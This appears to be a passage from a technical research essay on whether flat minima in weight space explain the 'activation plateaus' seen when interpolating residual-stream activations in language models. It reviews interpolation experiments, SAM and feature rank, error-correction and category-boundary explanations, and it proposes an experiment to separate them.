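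In the directions that activations do use, λ doesn't limit sensitivity. The model f(x) = θx has λ = ½ whether the target is x or 1,000x, but the second solution is a thousand times more sensitive to its input. Extra free directions in the weights don't necessarily reduce sensitivity either. Bushnaq and colleagues show that ten synchronised ReLU units, which are on for exactly the same training examples, usually give 100 free directions instead of the ten from ordinary rescaling, because the network can mix the units' weights and undo the mixing in the next layer. The mixing changes neither the network's output nor its Jacobian at the training inputs.

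A low λ therefore puts no limit on the Jacobian, whereas a low Hessian trace does, for squared error and unshared weights.

Flat activations and flat weights match more closely when the later layers ignore some directions of z. If the output doesn't respond to 10 of the 100 dimensions of z on any training example, the weights feeding those dimensions have no first-order effect, which gives the Hessian 10 × 100 = 1,000 zero eigenvalues. Some of these overlap with the 4,000 from unused inputs. The weight gradients ghᵀ combine at most 90 dimensions of g with 60 of h, so at most 90 × 60 = 5,400 eigenvalues are non-zero.

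Bushnaq and colleagues caution that directions with zero eigenvalues of this kind may not be truly free, because the output could still change at higher order. The flat directions in activation space also have to be the same for every example. If they differ, the gradients together can still span all 100 dimensions.

Merging examples can flatten the weights as well. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the gradients of the output with respect to all later weights are the same for both inputs. A network with one output that merges 1,000 training examples into ten points has at most ten independent gradients for those later weights, so the block of the Hessian for those weights has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues under squared error. The output can still be very sensitive when activations move away from those ten points.

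### Sharpness-aware training and feature rank

If unused activation dimensions make weights flatter, a method that searches for flat minima might reduce the number of dimensions in use. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM does this. They defined feature rank as the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of the variance in a layer's activations.

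In 18-layer residual networks trained on three image datasets, SAM substantially reduced the feature rank at an intermediate layer. The table gives the feature rank of two public ImageNet models, measured on 12,800 images. One is a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and the other is Mixer-B/16, which does not use attention.

| Position in network | ViT, standard | ViT, SAM | Mixer, standard | Mixer, SAM |
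|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| Three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

The rank fell everywhere except three quarters of the way through the Mixer. At the same relative depth in one larger vision transformer, it fell from 595 to 314.

Halfway through the smaller transformer, SAM left 66 more dimensions almost unused. If the remaining 1% of the variance were negligible, a following layer with 3,072 outputs would gain about 200,000 nearly free weight directions. But an activation direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output, so feature rank alone doesn't show how many weight directions are nearly free.

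In a simple two-layer network, Andriushchenko and colleagues traced part of the fall in rank to units that SAM switched off completely. This might happen because, by the outer-product formula, the gradient for a unit's outgoing weights is proportional to the unit's activation. SAM penalises large gradients, and reducing activations that the network can do without would lower that penalty. The mechanism can be more complicated in deep networks, especially those with skip connections and attention.

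Lower feature rank did not make these networks generalise better. As the SAM radius increased, the rank kept falling, but test error fell and then rose. When Andriushchenko and colleagues directly forced features to have a low rank, generalisation on natural data did not improve.

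## Flat regions in the activations of language models

The Jacobian describes how a network responds to tiny changes in its activations. In language models, researchers have also tested large changes by moving an activation all the way from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output often barely changes at first, then switches abruptly, then barely changes again. Researchers call the regions of little change activation plateaus, or stable regions.

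### Blending two prompts

A language model keeps one vector for each token, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Researchers call the running totals the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small fully connected network that processes each token separately.

The interpolation experiment starts with two prompts that differ only in their last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The model's top prediction was "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second. The experiment has four steps:

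1. Run the model on both prompts and record the last token's activation after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
2. Compute a blend, A + α(B − A), for values of α between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace A with the blend and let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Compare the resulting output x with the outputs x_A and x_B that the model gives for A and B.

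A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the two prompts' activations differ only at the last token. Replacing A with B therefore reproduces the second prompt's output exactly.

One measure of the output's position between the two endpoints is

relative distance = ‖x − x_A‖ / (‖x − x_A‖ + ‖x − x_B‖)

Janiak and colleagues instead divide ‖x − x_A‖ by ‖x_B − x_A‖. If the remaining layers were linear, both measures would equal α and the graph would be a straight line. When there are plateaus, the curve stays near 0 for the first part of the blend, rises steeply at a boundary, and levels off near 1.

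A flat curve doesn't always mean a small Jacobian, because both measures are relative. Suppose the outputs for two prompts are 10 apart in one model and 50 apart in another, and the curves start with slopes of 1 and 0.2. The second curve looks much flatter, but in both models the output initially moves by 10 per unit of α.

The thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines a plateau more formally, as the connected region containing a given activation in which the output stays within a distance r of that activation's output. The plateau's size depends on r, much as the volume of low-loss parameters depends on the tolerance ε.

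### Overlapping features and error correction

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and only a few are active at once. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so an active feature also has a small component along the directions of others.

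Suppose GPT-2 small represents features as random directions in its 768-dimensional activations, and 100 of these features are active at strength 1. Each inactive feature then gets a false reading of about √(100/768), or 0.36. A layer that computed new features from these readings would pass the errors on, and later layers would add to them. A network that computes with overlapping features therefore needs some form of error correction, such as thresholds that discard weak readings.

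Error correction of this kind should produce plateaus. A step in a random direction changes each feature's reading by about a 28th of the step's length, and thresholds could remove most of that change. A step of the same length along one feature changes that feature's reading by the step's full length, so it should reach the edge of the plateau sooner.

Heimersheim and Mendel took ten-token passages of web text and rotated the last token's activation in random directions near the start of GPT-2 small. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

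They also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because follow-up work suggested the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

A commenter on the post argued that the results don't require superposition. A model that performs well has to give similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real activations, but nothing in training makes it stable around random vectors. Heimersheim found this reasonable but replied that it doesn't explain how the model achieves the stability. When he perturbed the last of the 12 layers instead of the second, the difference between real and random activations disappeared. The stability therefore comes from the layers in between, not from the final conversion into probabilities.

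In a follow-up, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the team built more realistic artificial activations by combining features found with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features. According to Nonaka, real activations still had more pronounced plateaus than these artificial ones.

### Training and model size

Janiak and colleagues repeated the interpolation in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest Qwen2 model, pairs of prompts with different meanings gave two flat stretches separated by a jump. Similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines, which they interpret as both prompts lying in the same stable region. A straight line is weaker evidence of this than a plateau, because a very gradual boundary could also produce one. The contrast between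 similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

They then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In randomly initialised models the curves were close to straight, so the architecture alone does not produce stable regions. The curves became steeper in the middle as training continued, and were steeper in larger models. The curves for OLMo-1B stopped getting steeper earlier in training than those for OLMo-7B. Because these passages differ in more than their last token, each blend ends with the second passage's last activation in the first passage's context, a combination that no real text would produce.

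The average curve could sharpen because the boundaries become more abrupt or because more pairs have a boundary between them. To look at the boundaries directly, Janiak and colleagues took a plane through three real activations and coloured each point by which of the three activations' outputs the model's output there most resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, solid patches appeared and their borders sharpened, and in some planes a patch seemed to split in two.

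The patches are large compared with the regions in which every hidden unit keeps the same sign. Hundreds or thousands of units changed sign during a blend that seemed to cross only one boundary, so a boundary is not just the point where one unit switches on.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method.

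### Where plateaus form

In 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim investigated which parts of GPT-2 Large create plateaus. They blended activations at one layer and recorded the result at each later layer. The curves became flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with every additional layer. When they held the number of intervening layers constant, the effect was strongest early in the model but still present late.

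Freezing the output of every MLP block at its average over the blend removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention blocks in the same way had little effect. The plateaus were also almost unchanged in a version of the model without LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations before each block. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2 with LayerNorm, so a model trained without LayerNorm from the start might behave differently.

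The Jacobians of the MLP blocks were small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary. More hidden units also changed sign per unit of distance there.

However, the skip connection passes a perturbation on at full size even when the MLP Jacobian is small, so a block can shrink the perturbation only by adding something that partly cancels it. The plateau may instead form because the space between the two prompts' activations expands. If small changes near A keep their size while the distance between the two outputs grows twentyfold, the relative slope near A falls from 1 to 0.05.

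Nonaka proposes that depth widens plateaus because the network is continuous. Continuity guarantees that, for any tolerance at the output, each earlier layer has some small region whose outputs stay within that tolerance. But that region could shrink with each layer further back, as it would if each layer doubled distances. Continuity also holds for random networks, which Janiak and colleagues found to have nearly straight curves. Nonaka acknowledges that the argument needs an account of training.

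### Flat weights as an explanation

Shinkle and Heimersheim ask, but don't answer, whether flat regions of the loss landscape could explain why real activations lie on broad plateaus with small Jacobians. The one-layer bound is a reason to expect some connection, since it limits a network's sensitivity to its activations by its sensitivity to its weights. Such a connection would also fit the finding that real activations are more stable than random ones, because training flattens the loss only for inputs that resemble real text.

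But the bound can fail when tokens share weights, as they do in language models, and it doesn't predict an abrupt boundary between training activations. If plateaus form mainly because the space between prompts expands, the bound covers the wrong part of the curve.

Raw curvature can't explain the plateaus either, because rescaling an attention head's value and output weights changes the curvature but not the plateaus. Any real connection must involve a measure of flatness that such rescaling doesn't change.

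*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) suggests a possible link between flat minima and flat regions in the activations, through the MLP blocks. It relates a form of flatness to the share of hidden units that are active. A ReLU unit that is off gives its weights zero gradient and doesn't pass on small changes in its input. At flat minima where few units are active, the MLP blocks could therefore respond little to small perturbations. GPT-2's units have a smooth activation function and don't switch off completely, so this would apply to them only approximately.

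Flat weights and flat activations can also have a common cause. Consider the single unit tanh(wx), which has to give opposite answers for x = 1 and x = −1. Increasing w from 1 to 3 has these effects:

| Sensitivity | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| To the activation, at x = 1 | 0.42 | 0.030 |
| To the weight, at x = 1 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| To the activation, at the boundary x = 0 | 1 | 3 |

The unit saturates at both inputs, which makes it less sensitive to both its weight and its activation, while the boundary gets steeper. A correlation between flat weights and plateaus in trained models would therefore not show that flat weights cause the plateaus.

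### Error correction and category boundaries

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction of error correction. If a model protects its features and suppresses noise, its output should change sooner when an activation moves along one feature than when it moves along a mixture of two. They summarised the comparison with an exponent p. A p of 2 means that mixing two directions makes no difference, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each, while a p above 2 means that the activation has to move further along a mixture to leave the plateau.

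The candidate feature directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for these directions and 2.02 for differences between randomly paired activations. Rotating the candidate directions towards random ones brought p back to about 2. In five other models, p was also above 2 for the candidate directions.

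This is evidence for error correction that flat weights alone don't explain. To first order, the squared change in the output is a quadratic function of the step, and a quadratic function can't favour more directions than the activation has dimensions. But the effect is small. At p = 2.3, the sine of the rotation angle has to be only about 5% larger for an even mixture than for a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think p is too low because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy denoising network designed by Vaintrob, where they knew the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell when they rotated away from those features.

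They also acknowledge that plateaus might have a cause other than error correction. Training could produce general robustness, or later layers could pull activations back towards a surface where real activations lie, without treating features individually.

A third explanation is that plateaus are like the regions of a classifier. The model should predict one set of words after "very" and another after "in", but activations halfway between those for the two words never occur in training. The model can fit the training data by sorting activations into groups and switching abruptly from one to the next.

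Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues provide some support for this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). They moved activations around circles in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much the layers stretched each part of the circle. Pairs of real activations were usually separated by a barrier, a part of the circle that the layers stretched strongly, whereas artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one region. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

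Some regions correspond to recognisable categories. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text each occupied its own region. Finlayson and colleagues used this to make the model switch from English to Chinese. They moved each activation by a step chosen to end inside the Chinese region. On Wikipedia text, the model's top choice was then a non-Chinese token 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the best single step applied to every activation. On other web text the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. These modest improvements suggest that the boundaries affect the model's predictions.

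The same results also fit error correction, because crossing a feature's threshold would change the prediction abruptly too. Training networks on a task with continuous answers could separate the two explanations, because the networks would still have to suppress interference but would have no categories to distinguish. Nonaka plans to look for plateaus in residual networks trained on both classification and function approximation. If plateaus were equally strong in both tasks, category boundaries could not be the main cause.

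The three explanations are also compatible. A network might learn category boundaries because its task requires them, implement them with thresholds that remove noise, and end up with flatter weights as a result.

### Plateaus sharpen while λ̂ rises

Plateaus sharpen during training. λ̂ also mostly rises in the transformers where researchers have tracked it, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets such a rise as the solution becoming more complex and less degenerate. This is evidence against the simplest weight-flatness explanation, that plateaus sharpen because the weights become steadily more degenerate.

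This doesn't rule out a connection between flatter weights and wider plateaus among models that have learned equally much. Learning to distinguish "very" from "in" requires fixing weights that were previously free, which raises λ̂. It also creates a boundary between two plateaus. Both quantities can therefore rise because the model has learned more, even if flatter weights would widen its plateaus at a given level of performance. The two trends also come from different models, and λ itself does not bound the Jacobian.

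No published study appears to have measured both weight flatness and plateaus in the same language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) came closest in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied a bracket-matching task in Pythia-1B at 154 points during training. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks, they measured how sensitive the predictions were to its weights and how much the predictions changed when they removed its output.

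Changes in the two measures had a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for other factors, although much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. Ji and colleagues also note that changing a block's weights has exactly the same effect as inserting the resulting change in its output into the original network. This connects weight changes to activation changes, but removing a whole output is very different from changing an activation slightly, so the experiment doesn't show whether flatter weights come with wider plateaus.

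### A test that could decide

A better test would train models that perform equally well but differ in flatness, then compare their plateaus. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) has already done much of the first part. It trained language models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimiser. Among 60-million-parameter models with the same pretraining loss, those trained with SAM lost less of their original ability when later trained on new data. SAM models were also more robust to random noise in their weights.

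Larger models have sharper plateaus, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that wider networks were also much less sensitive to random weight changes. Model size could therefore produce a correlation between plateau sharpness and sensitivity to weight changes without any direct link between them, so a comparison of the two should hold size constant.

Matching the loss matters because noisier training tends to find wider but shallower basins, which have higher loss. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) calls this a depth–flatness trade-off. But SAM models often have a higher loss after the same number of tokens, so a SAM model with a matching loss may have trained for longer, which could sharpen its plateaus. The experiment should also compare models after equal numbers of tokens and check that their predictions are about equally confident.

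One could measure flatness by adding noise to each weight in proportion to its size. λ̂ would be a useful second measure, but Ji and colleagues found that the sampler usually used to estimate it moved Pythia's weights by several times their size and changed the model's predictions. The sampler would have to stay close enough to the trained weights to preserve the model's behaviour.

An experiment on the plateaus should give every model the same prompt pairs. One measure of a plateau's width is how far an activation can move before the relative distance reaches 0.1. The experiment also needs to measure the distance between the two final outputs and the Jacobian from the early layer to the output, including the path that skips the MLP blocks. Researchers could then tell whether a plateau is flat because small changes shrink or because the space between prompts expands.

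If flatter weights cause plateaus, flatter models should have wider plateaus and smaller Jacobians at real activations. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has other effects, such as lowering feature rank, so the result should also hold when the flatness comes from a higher learning rate. If the Jacobians shrink but the plateaus stay the same width, flat weights reduce sensitivity but don't determine where the plateaus end. If the models clearly differ in flatness but neither measure changes, weight flatness is probably not the main cause.

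The reverse experiment would add noise to activations during training and again match the loss. If plateaus widened while the weights stayed equally sharp, this would show that wider plateaus do not require flatter weights.
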